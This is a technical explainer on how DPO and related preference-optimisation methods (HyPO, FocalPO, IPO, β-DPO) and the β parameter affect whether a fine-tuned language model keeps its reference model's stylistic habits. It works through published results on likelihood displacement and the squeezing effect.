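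By a rough calculation, DPO needs about 2.9 times as many steps as HyPO to bring the ornate answer to even odds at β = 0.1, but only 1.1 times as many at β = 0.01. This assumes plain gradient descent and that a given gradient weight always moves the margin by the same amount.

HyPO also weakens the inheritance of a habit that raters neither like nor dislike. If the reference model again has list odds of 4 to 1 and raters are evenly split, DPO leaves the odds unchanged. HyPO keeps the reference margin at log 4 for pairs in which the list won, but raises it from −log 4 to zero for pairs in which the list lost. At any β, the two sets of pairs balance at log-odds of log 2, halfway between zero and log 4, which gives a list rate of 67%.

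### What HyPO gained, and from which change

Yuan and colleagues first tested the clipping alone. They trained the same Llama 3 SFT model on UltraFeedback with DPO and with HyPO, keeping β at 0.01 and all other settings equal. The policy ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers was 24.3% after DPO and 28.8% after HyPO.

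In this controlled comparison, HyPO does better at β = 0.01 than the small change in weight on any mildly pessimistic pair would suggest. One possible reason is that many margins in UltraFeedback are large. Another is that clipping maintains the training signal on almost half the dataset, which may help for reasons unrelated to the order of any one pair.

The headline result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across two benchmarks and four starting models. It comes from a fuller recipe, which also uses a SimPO-trained reference model and subtracts a constant of 10 nats from the margin to keep up the training pressure. The ablations for the Llama 3 model that began as a pretrained model separate these parts:

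| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% |
| HyPO, clipping only | 28.8% |
| HyPO without the SimPO-trained reference | 29.3% |
| HyPO without the constant | 33.2% |
| Full HyPO | 34.7% |

Clipping accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points, and most of the rest comes from the better reference model. The 41.2% therefore does not measure how much premature satisfaction harms ordinary DPO.

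### The case for a low weight

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) improved results by weighting pairs in nearly the opposite way. It multiplied the DPO loss by p^0.05, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice under the Bradley–Terry formula. This factor reduces the influence of pairs with a low p. With an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.2% under DPO to 54.7%. Giving more weight to pairs with a low p produced worse results than plain DPO.

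*FocalPO* conflicts with HyPO less than it seems to. *FocalPO* counts a pair as misranked if Δ_θ is below Δ_ref, meaning the policy has moved in the wrong direction since training began. Premature satisfaction concerns pairs on which the policy has moved in the right direction but not far enough. With Δ_ref = −3, Δ_θ = −1 and β = 1, p is 0.88, so *FocalPO* treats the pair as correct and barely changes its weight. One could give less weight to pairs that training has made worse and more to those it has only partly corrected.

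*Pre-DPO* disagrees more directly, arguing that the reference model helps identify which pairs are worth learning from. If the reference model is good, a pair that conflicts with it is likely to be too hard or mislabelled, and giving that pair a low weight protects the policy. As evidence, the paper reports that using an already preference-trained model as the reference raised length-controlled win rate by an average of 2.5 points. Yuan and colleagues concede part of this argument. They list label noise as a limitation of HyPO, because clipping strengthens the signal from a wrong label when the reference model correctly favours the other response.

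Which side of the dispute is right depends on what the pessimistic pairs, those that conflict with the reference model, contain. If they are mostly annotators' mistakes, DPO should stop learning from them early. But a stylistic habit of the SFT model would produce disagreements that all point the same way, unlike random mistakes. These pairs may be the most informative ones in the dataset for removing such a habit.

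### When a negative margin is no error

Both the ranking condition and HyPO use zero as the threshold between a right and a wrong policy margin. Zero does not clearly separate the two for whole responses, because every additional token lowers a response's probability. A long good answer will therefore usually be less probable than a short poor one.

The hardest pair that Chen and colleagues print is an extreme example. A user has just decided to check a company's reviews on Trustpilot. The chosen reply is about 150 words of advice on virtual private networks, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the rejected reply a log-probability 457.6 nats higher than the chosen one. At the best checkpoint, the average loss on this pair over three runs was 3.05, far above the starting value, so in at least one run training had widened that gap. But any reasonable language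 model would give a two-word stock phrase a higher probability than a particular 150-word reply, and a model can write long, helpful replies most of the time without ever ranking the chosen reply in this pair above the rejected one.

Wording has a similar effect. If the reference model gives one word a probability of 0.2 and an equally good synonym 0.002, choosing the synonym lowers the answer's log-probability under that model by 4.6 nats. Five such choices lower it by 23 nats, more than the whole preference for the ornate answer in the earlier example.

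To account for length, Chen and colleagues also report accuracies after dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens. On the HH-RLHF test data, this raised the accuracy of the models they examined from about 46% to between 49% and 53%. Length thus explains why the models did worse than chance, but they were still close to chance after the correction. The correction is also problematic, they note, because nobody knows how to sample text from length-normalised probabilities.

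Yuan and colleagues found that 45% of pairs in UltraFeedback are pessimistic, computed without length normalisation. That is close to the 50% expected if labels had nothing to do with response probabilities. Sequence probability is therefore a poor guide to the judge's preferences, but the figure doesn't show that the reference model has a bad habit in 45% of cases.

A better ranking also does not guarantee better text. In the Pythia run, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the policy's answers with those of the reference model. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early on. As the policy moved further from its starting point, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still falling. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model gained in pretraining. Neither measure can substitute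 for the other, although they need not diverge, since HyPO improved both in Yuan and colleagues' controlled run.

### From rankings to habits

These studies measure rankings and win rates. None counts lists, stock openings or any other stylistic habit before and after training. A ranking can be a misleading substitute for such a count.

A habit can change a great deal while few rankings flip. Suppose that training lowers the log-odds of a list by 4 nats on every prompt. A model that wrote lists 80% of the time would then write them 7% of the time. But among pairs where the rejected response is a list, only those with a reference margin between −4 and 0 would change order. Where wording or length put the margin at −50, the model would still rank the list higher. A habit can therefore nearly disappear with a flip rate below 10%, like the one in the Pythia run.

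The gradient weight wouldn't have prevented this change either. After a shift of 4 nats at β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.40. Even a habit that appears 99% of the time is only 4.6 nats from even odds, so at the usual values of β the weight falls little because of the habit alone.

A greater danger is that other differences between the responses shrink the pair's weight before training reverses the habit. The weight falls as the total margin grows, and training can raise that margin through the content or exact wording of the chosen response as well as its style. Suppose the margin on a pair grows by 30 nats, with only 1 nat coming from a general shift away from lists. At β = 0.1 the weight drops to 0.05, a tenth of its starting value, while the list rate falls only from 80% to 60%. The pair still contains the same evidence against lists but now contributes little to training. This can happen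 even on a pair that was never pessimistic, where HyPO offers no protection.

This problem should be smaller when the responses in a pair differ in little besides the habit. The bold-section experiment by Geng and colleagues fits that expectation, since a difference of one section per pair was enough to cut the habit sharply.

Yuan and colleagues give sample answers from models trained in a more ordinary way. Asked for the best exercises for beginners, the models trained with DPO, SimPO and HyPO all begin "As a beginner, it's essential to start with exercises that are", continue with a numbered list and add a second list headed "Remember to". SimPO has no reference term, so this phrasing doesn't require one. But answers to one question can't establish a habit, and without the starting model's answer, we can't tell whether the three models inherited the phrasing or learned it from the preference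 data.

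## What the beta parameter does to inherited habits

Lowering β lets the policy move further from the reference model and increases the effect of every preference in the data, including weak and accidental ones. Experiments with different values of β show both effects. Theoretical work also shows that even a large β doesn't always keep the policy close to the reference model.

### A price and a scale

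DPO derives from an objective that subtracts β units of reward for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy therefore departs from the reference only where the gain in reward outweighs this penalty.

In the DPO loss, −log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), β converts a change in log-probabilities into a difference in reward. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. To match that rate, the policy margin Δ_θ has to exceed the reference margin Δ_ref by 2/β, which is 2 nats at β = 1, 20 nats at β = 0.1 and 200 nats at β = 0.01.

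β multiplies the gradient, so with plain gradient descent a run at β = 0.01 would start ten times more slowly than one at β = 0.1. AdamW and similar optimisers rescale gradients, which largely cancels this factor, but they don't change how far a pair's margin must move before its gradient weight falls. The weight drops from 0.5 to 0.1 once the margin has moved by 2.2/β, which is 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01.

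### One setting for every habit

Under the odds rule, a habit's log-odds in the trained model equal its log-odds in the reference model plus Δr/β. Lowering β enlarges Δr/β but doesn't change the reference log-odds.

Suppose the reference model uses lists in 80% of its answers and ends 5% of them with "I hope this helps!" Raters oppose lists by 60 to 40. The closing phrase wins 52% of its comparisons, perhaps by accident. If the two habits are independent, the best policy has these rates:

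| β | Answers with a list | Answers with the closing phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | almost 0% | 99.4% |

At β = 0.1, most of the lists are gone and the closing phrase is twice as common as before. At β = 0.01, the lists are gone entirely, but nearly every answer ends with the same sentence. So lowering β removes only the habits that are less common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

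### A sweep from 0.1 to 0.005

These rates describe an optimum that real runs don't reach. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied β in actual training. They started from two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tülu 2, built on Llama 2. Each model also served as its own reference.

The preference data came from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. The response with the highest GPT-4 score became the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. Each run made three passes through the data, and the researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the policy's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs.

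| β | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tülu 2: win rate | Tülu 2: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57% | 43.5% | 8.50% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 49.5% | 9.38% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 51.3% | 9.96% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 54.4% | 10.46% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 60.5% | 7.86% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | 70.4% | degenerate output | 68.0% |

Both models did best at a β below the 0.1 that the developers of Zephyr and Tülu 2 had used. Halving β from its best value left the Tülu model worse than it was before DPO, and halving β again ruined the model's output.

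The exact best value of β is uncertain. Mistral's win rate dipped at 0.05, and its results at 0.02 and 0.01 were practically equal. The figures have no error bars, and with 804 test prompts a win rate near 15% has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. A smaller Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters also peaked at 0.02, but its win rates for β between 0.1 and 0.005 differed by only about one point. The collapse at very low β is clearer, because the Qwen2 model degenerated too, at a β of 0.001.

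Ranking accuracy rises steadily as β falls. Liu and colleagues describe its correlation with β as positive, but it is negative in their data. Accuracy under the implicit reward, which depends only on the direction in which training has moved a pair, does not rise consistently. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.005, this accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 71.8% to 76.6% for Mistral and fell from 77.3% to 75.0% for Tülu 2. Thus β had a large influence on how far pairs moved but little influence on the direction.

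The extra distance from the reference model did not always help. At β = 0.01, both policies ranked 60.5% of pairs correctly, but one had its best win rate while the other had fallen below its starting point. The degenerate Tülu model ranked a higher share of pairs correctly, 68%.

### Large changes in a few tokens

Liu and colleagues also looked for the source of this instability in individual tokens. For each token in the vocabulary, they averaged the change in log-probability between the reference model and the trained Mistral model. A small share of tokens changed far more than the rest, and this share grew as β fell. Some changes reached −10 nats, which makes a token about 22,000 times less probable. Among frequent tokens, the log-probability of the one that ends a response fell the most, and outputs generally became longer at low β.

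The DPO loss allows such extremes because it adds up the changes in token log-probabilities over a whole response. The response's log-probability changes by 30 nats whether 300 tokens each shift by 0.1 nats or three tokens each shift by 10.

Some stylistic habits depend on a single token. If a model begins 80% of its answers with "Great", a drop of 10 nats in the log-odds of that token cuts the rate to about 0.02%. Unless the model has learned to recognise where the word is appropriate, the same change also suppresses it there. The study did not measure any opening like this, so the example only illustrates what a change of that size could do.

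### When every label agrees

In one common case, where every rater prefers the same response of a pair, β places no limit on how far the best policy departs from the reference. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Bradley–Terry model can fit a 100% preference only with an infinite reward difference. Dividing that difference by β leaves it infinite, so the best policy gives the rejected response zero probability, however large β is.

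This can happen even when raters disagree. If 80% of raters would prefer the first response, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time. Preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, so there is no second label to show any disagreement.

On such a pair, β influences how fast the model moves away from the reference, and the length of training determines where it ends up. If the margin could move freely under plain gradient descent, each doubling of training time late in a run would add about (log 2)/β to it, which is 7 nats at β = 0.1 and 69 nats at β = 0.01.

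The argument applies fully to a stylistic habit when the habit distinguishes chosen from rejected responses in the same way throughout the dataset. This was the case in the bold-section experiment by Geng and colleagues, where the response with more sections was always the chosen one.

RLHF may be less vulnerable in practice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that its reward model usually underfits the labels, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

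Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the log-odds of winning, which can be infinite, with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. In the notation used here, the loss for one pair is, up to a constant factor,

(Δ_θ − Δ_ref − 1/(2β))²

The IPO loss is lowest when the margin has moved by exactly 1/(2β), which is 0.5 nats at β = 1 and 5 nats at β = 0.1, and it rises again if the policy goes further. If the plain response wins every comparison for the model that uses lists 80% of the time, the best policy under DPO never writes a list. Under IPO, the best policy still uses lists 71% of the time at β = 1 and 2.6% of the time at β = 0.1.

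At the same β, IPO keeps the trained model closer to the reference model than DPO does. If a share p of raters prefers one response, IPO moves the log-odds by (p − ½)/β, while DPO moves them by log(p/(1 − p))/β. Near an even split, the IPO shift is only about a quarter as large. With raters 60:40 against lists and β = 0.1, IPO lowers a list rate of 80% to 60%, while DPO lowers it to 6.5%.

A finite target can also preserve a habit that developers want to remove. In the earlier example, the reference model favours an ornate rejected answer by 20 nats. At β = 0.1, IPO's target policy still favours it by 15 nats.

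The experiments in the IPO paper involve no language models. In one, a policy chooses among three actions, and the training data contain the preferences a over b, b over c and a over c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put all the probability on a at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when β was large. This confirms the mathematics, but ordinary DPO runs, such as Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, may stop long before they approach that limit.

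### Responses that the data never show

The KL divergence in the penalised objective is an average over the policy's own outputs, so to estimate it a developer has to sample responses from the policy and compare their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The DPO loss uses only the responses in the dataset, so it never measures the divergence that β is supposed to penalise. The IPO loss doesn't measure it either. An appendix to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' paper shows that a response missing from the data can take any share of the probability without affecting the IPO loss.

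Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that the divergence can become infinite as a result. Their proof uses three possible responses. As a numerical example, suppose the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third none. The first two are equally good, but the policy's implicit reward for each is 0.01 too low. The difference between the two rewards is still correct, so the error doesn't change the DPO loss. At β = 0.1, each of the first two responses loses 9.5% of its probability to the third. At β = 0.01, the same reward error makes each lose 63%.

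The divergence is infinite in both cases because the reference model gives the third response zero probability. Language models rarely do that, so their divergence is normally finite, though it can be large. If the third response had a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, the divergence at β = 0.1 would be about 9 nats.

In RLHF, a bounded reward guarantees a limit on how far the best policy can diverge from the reference model, a guarantee that DPO lacks. The best policy must score at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. The best policy's penalty, β times its KL divergence from the reference model, can therefore be no larger than its gain in average reward. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the gain is at most 2R and the divergence at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats.

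Song and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for DPO only under global coverage, which means that the reference model gives every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. The permitted error grows in proportion to C. A typical 300-token response may have a probability of 10⁻²⁹, so C would have to be at least 10²⁹, which makes the guarantee of little use for text. RLHF needs only a weaker form of coverage, limited to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, but the constant in that guarantee can also be very large.

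Measurements show that DPO policies move a long way from the reference model. Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. After one pass of DPO, the divergence from the reference was 45 nats for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 69 nats for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, that is at least 1.3 nats per token, so a typical token was at least 3.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

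They then added an explicit KL penalty, estimated on fresh samples from the policy, which need no preference labels. They call the method HyPO, but it is unrelated to the clipping method of the same name by Yuan and colleagues. The divergence fell to 27 and 49 nats, and the win rate against human-written summaries rose from 42.2% to 46.4% for the smaller model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for the larger one. At least in this task, much of DPO's divergence from the reference model had no benefit.

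The added penalty acts on everything the policy writes, so it should also help preserve habits that the preference pairs never contrast, including ones a developer would like to lose. The experiments didn't count any such habits, so this remains a prediction.

### Changing β during training

A single β may not suit a whole dataset. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of the HH-RLHF data. One contained the original pairs, in which the two responses are similar in quality. In the other, an SFT Pythia model wrote all the rejected responses, which widened the gap in quality. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 42% to 33%. On the wide-gap pairs, raising β tended to improve the win rate.

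Wu and colleagues attribute the harm from a low β on wide-gap pairs to overfitting. Based on the odds rule, the policy may be overfitting to differences in style between the sources of the responses. If one source writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any difference in style between them separates chosen from rejected responses throughout the data, and a low β magnifies all such differences. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

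Their method adjusts β as training proceeds. For pair i, the formula is

β_i = β₀ [1 + α(M_i − M₀)]

Here M_i is the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses, M₀ is a running average of these differences, β₀ is usually 0.1, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. β is higher for pairs that the policy already separates clearly. A second version uses one β for every pair in a batch, based on the batch's average M.

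On a mixture with 40% wide-gap pairs, setting β for each batch gave a win rate of 34.9%, compared with 29.2% for a fixed β and 16.8% for a separate β for each pair. The researchers found that using a separate β for each pair makes outliers more extreme, while averaging over a batch dampens them. On the unmixed HH-RLHF data, the batch version raised the win rate of a model with 2.8 billion parameters from 51.5% to 55.2%, and also filtering out unusual pairs raised it to 57.1%.

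None of these results measures how often a stylistic habit appears. Each batch contains pairs that affect many habits, so even a β adjusted for each batch cannot weaken the reference model's influence on lists while keeping it strong on a closing phrase.

### β in recent open recipes

Values of β in recent work can look far higher than 0.1 because the loss has changed. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains an SFT model from the open OLMo 2 family with β = 5, but it divides each response's log-ratio between policy and reference by the response's length, following what it calls the OLMo setting. For 300-token responses, a β of 5 is about as strong as 0.017 in the standard loss, which is close to the best values in the sweep by Liu and colleagues.

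*GroupDPO* (2026) includes a sweep on the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a newer model in the same family. It uses a variant of DPO that compares a group of eight responses to a prompt. Most runs also include a term that rewards the model for assigning high likelihood to good responses. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| β | Likelihood term | Earlier checkpoint | End of training |
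|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 38.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | Yes | 50.6 | 46.5 |
| 5 | Yes | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| 10 | Yes | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| 15 | Yes | 51.1 | 49.6 |

In the standard loss, β = 2 would hold the model very close to the reference, and a collapse to zero would be hard to explain. The loss here probably divides by length as well. At the earlier checkpoints, β makes almost no difference as long as the likelihood term is present. By the end, the runs at β = 2 and 5 have lost about four points, while those at 10 and 15 have lost little. The earlier checkpoint at β = 15 came only 39 steps before the end, so a difference of 1.5 points may be noise. These results suggest that a higher β makes the stopping point matter less, at least for mathematical ability.

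The stopping point may also matter for style because of how developers now build preference data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a preference stage based on Geng and colleagues' delta learning, in which the developers pair good responses with deliberately worse ones to widen the difference in quality. Wu and colleagues' findings would support a higher β for such pairs. But because the construction method decides which response wins, a stylistic difference between the two sources of responses could favour the same side in nearly every pair. In that case, β alone does not limit the final distance from the reference model.

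The learning rate also limits how far the policy drifts from the SFT model. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) summarises Hugging Face's account of its SmolLM3 model in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The preference stage used anchored preference optimisation, a method related to DPO, and worked best with a learning rate of about one millionth, typically a tenth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning.

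## Why chosen responses lose probability and where it goes

During DPO training, the chosen responses often lose probability along with the rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, defining it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so other responses must gain what these lose. If the gains go to responses that the SFT model already favoured, displacement could strengthen that model's stylistic habits without any support from the preference data.

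### A growing margin with falling probabilities

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and it falls as that margin grows. In the sky example, the loss could fall even though "blue." became less probable, because the probability of "green." fell by a larger factor.

The loss allows chosen responses to lose probability, but that doesn't explain why this is common. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a gradient step raises the probability of every response that wins all its comparisons, for an idealised policy in which each response's probability changes independently. Kim and colleagues found that one step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of a response with a similar meaning, but one step on a whole dataset lowered the probability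 of many chosen responses. They attribute this drop partly to interference between responses with similar meanings.

A large fall in log-probability can be hard to notice in the text. A loss of 10 nats spread evenly over 300 tokens makes each token only 3.3% less probable, and the model may still write a similar kind of answer.

### The average log-ratio under the reference model

One explanation for the fall involves the reference model directly. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, consider responses sampled from the reference model and average the log-ratio between policy and reference over them:

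E_{y∼π_ref} log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

The last step uses the definition of the KL divergence, with the two models in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-ratio starts at zero and falls below it as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model, regardless of the direction or the loss.

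If "list" and "no list" are treated as the only two responses of the model whose list rate falls from 80% to 6.5%, the log-probability of "list" falls by 2.51 nats and that of "no list" rises by 1.54. The average change, weighted by the reference probabilities, is 0.8 × (−2.51) + 0.2 × 1.54 ≈ −1.70 nats.

In this example, the plain answer is the chosen one, and it gained probability. The identity forces down the average log-ratio over all the reference model's responses, but the log-ratios of the chosen ones need not fall. Rafailov and Hejna's paper connects the two by noting that developers often fine-tune on the chosen responses first and use the result as the reference model. If fine-tuning reproduces the distribution of chosen responses exactly, those responses are typical samples from the reference model, and their average log-ratio has to fall.

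Real fine-tuning is never exact. If π_w is the distribution of chosen responses, their average log-ratio is

KL(π_w ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_w ‖ π_θ)

which is positive when the policy has come closer to the chosen responses than the reference model was. Chosen responses in a style that the SFT model has hardly learned therefore have room to gain.

The experiment in *From r to Q* fits the derivation. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, with and without fine-tuning beforehand. When the model was fine-tuned first, the implicit rewards of both responses fell while the gap between them grew. The implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed above zero when that step was left out. But fine-tuning cannot be the whole cause, since Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in pretrained models without it. *C2-DPO* proves more generally that both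 responses tend to lose probability at the optimum of the problem that DPO in effect solves.

None of these derivations identifies the style of the responses that gain probability. Identifying it requires looking at how a network produces its probabilities.

### Similar responses and the CHES score

A language model turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its unembedding. The dot product of the two vectors is the token's logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. When DPO trains the model to prefer one token over another, it moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points in that direction, including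 tokens that appear in neither response.

Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with unembeddings of 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", and a hidden embedding of 0.5. The three probabilities are then 0.33, 0.55 and 0.12. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. If it reaches −0.5, the probabilities become 0.23 for "No", 0.14 for "Never" and 0.63 for "Yes". "No" is now more likely than "Never", as intended, but only "Yes", which has the opposite meaning, has gained probability.

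Razin and colleagues produced this effect in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to use a single token to agree or disagree with it. They fine-tuned the models for one pass on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts, and some of the tokens that gained probability.

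| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | forms of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | forms of "no" and "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

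In their terms, a gain in probability is benign when it goes to tokens that mean the same as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to tokens with a different meaning. Even benign gains can change style. In the run that preferred "Yes" over "No", Llama-3-8B moved nearly all the probability of "Yes" elsewhere, partly to versions with a lowercase first letter or a leading space. These versions kept the meaning but changed the form, although no preference label concerned capitals or spacing.

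For responses with several tokens, the analysis leads to the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory then predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score simplifies the theory by setting some coefficients to 1, because most of them were positive in the models the researchers examined.

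To test the score, Razin and colleagues sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by CHES and trained three models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, without exception. The chosen responses in the lowest-scoring pairs gained probability. Edit distance, which measures how much one text must change to become the other, did not predict displacement.

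Response length strongly affects the raw score. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length 1, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would score 100 × 200 − 100² = 10,000. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −20,000. Real embeddings are far from identical, but over 99% of their dot products in Llama-3-8B are positive, so pairs with a long rejected response tend to score high.

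### A common behaviour that training made rarer

Razin and colleagues then studied a behaviour that is easy to count, refusing unsafe requests. They took two instruction-tuned models that already refused most of the unsafe prompts in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and an automatic judge labelled them as refusals or not. Refusals won over compliant answers, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs should have made refusals more common, but it had the opposite effect:

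| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates for the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, also lowered the rate.

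The refusal rate fell sharply here, even though both responses in each pair were refusals and so showed no preference for or against refusing. In the bold-section experiment by Geng and colleagues, by contrast, pairs with equal numbers of sections left the average almost unchanged. Identical opening words cancel in the loss, but the later, differing words still produce gradients, and these change weights that the opening also depends on. When both responses share a habit, training therefore puts no direct pressure on it but can still change it as a side effect.

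### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the falling probabilities to the push against the rejected response. In a simple case, the model chooses among four tokens at a single position, and training can change each logit freely. A unit gradient step against one token lowers its logit by 1 − p, where p is its probability. The step also raises every other token's logit by that token's own probability, so the most probable of these gets the largest rise.

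| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After a step against D | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After a step against B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| After a step against A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

The step against D lowers D's probability by only 0.008, because it was already low. A gains 0.10, more than nine-tenths of it from B and C, which the step did not target. A second step against D raises A to 0.89. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In the step against B, most of A's gain comes from B. In the step against A, all the other tokens gain.

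The example leaves out the chosen response. If C is the chosen token at the same position and the step raises C as strongly as it lowers D, the probabilities become 0.61, 0.17, 0.21 and 0.003, so A loses probability and the squeeze disappears. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation. It is incomplete after the first token where the two responses differ, because they no longer share the same preceding text.

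The two forces also become unequal. The pull on a chosen token weakens as its probability approaches 1, while the push against a rejected token is strongest when its probability is close to 0. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses therefore weakens the pull before DPO begins. This is consistent with the experiments, in which more passes of fine-tuning made the probabilities fall faster during DPO. The push ends only when the pair's gradient weight shrinks, which takes a margin gain of tens of nats at β = 0.1.

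Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses to 500 prompts, along with paraphrases and unrelated sentences. Late in training, all of these were losing probability, while the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response was gaining it. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes, faster than the chosen responses had gained during fine-tuning.

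This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but weaker evidence that they concentrated on the tokens the SFT model had rated most likely, because the researchers picked the most likely tokens afresh at each measurement and the top token at a given position may have changed between measurements. Eight passes is also far more than most DPO runs make.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the diagnosis to models that process images and text. It links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses whose loss is already small but whose gradient is still large and noisy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the framework to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and defines a score for finding harmful tokens before the update.

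### What squeezing could do to a stock phrase

Suppose that at some point in an answer, the SFT model gives the start of "It's important to note" a probability of 0.70. The rejected response, written by another model, has a word there that the SFT model gives a probability of 0.01. By the arithmetic above, a unit step against that word raises the probability of the stock phrase to 0.80, even though neither response contains it. If the update carries over to similar points in other answers, the phrase becomes more common there too.

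Off-policy rejected responses should have the strongest effect of this kind, since they contain many words that the SFT model would seldom write. A rejected response from the SFT model itself would often contain the stock phrase, and a training step against that response would lower the phrase's probability to 0.60. Stock openings such as "Great question" should be less exposed than phrases in the middle or at the end, because both responses follow the same prompt, so raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one act on the same probability distribution at the first token.

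All of this is inferred from the mechanism. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing reinforces the starting model's biases and may explain repetitive text, but they measured log-probabilities and did not count phrases in generated answers. Their closest finding on style comes from supervised fine-tuning, where training on one ChatGPT response raised the probability of other ChatGPT responses, however different their content. They guess that the shared idioms act as a fingerprint. If so, updates spread between responses partly through shared style, as the argument about stock phrases requires.

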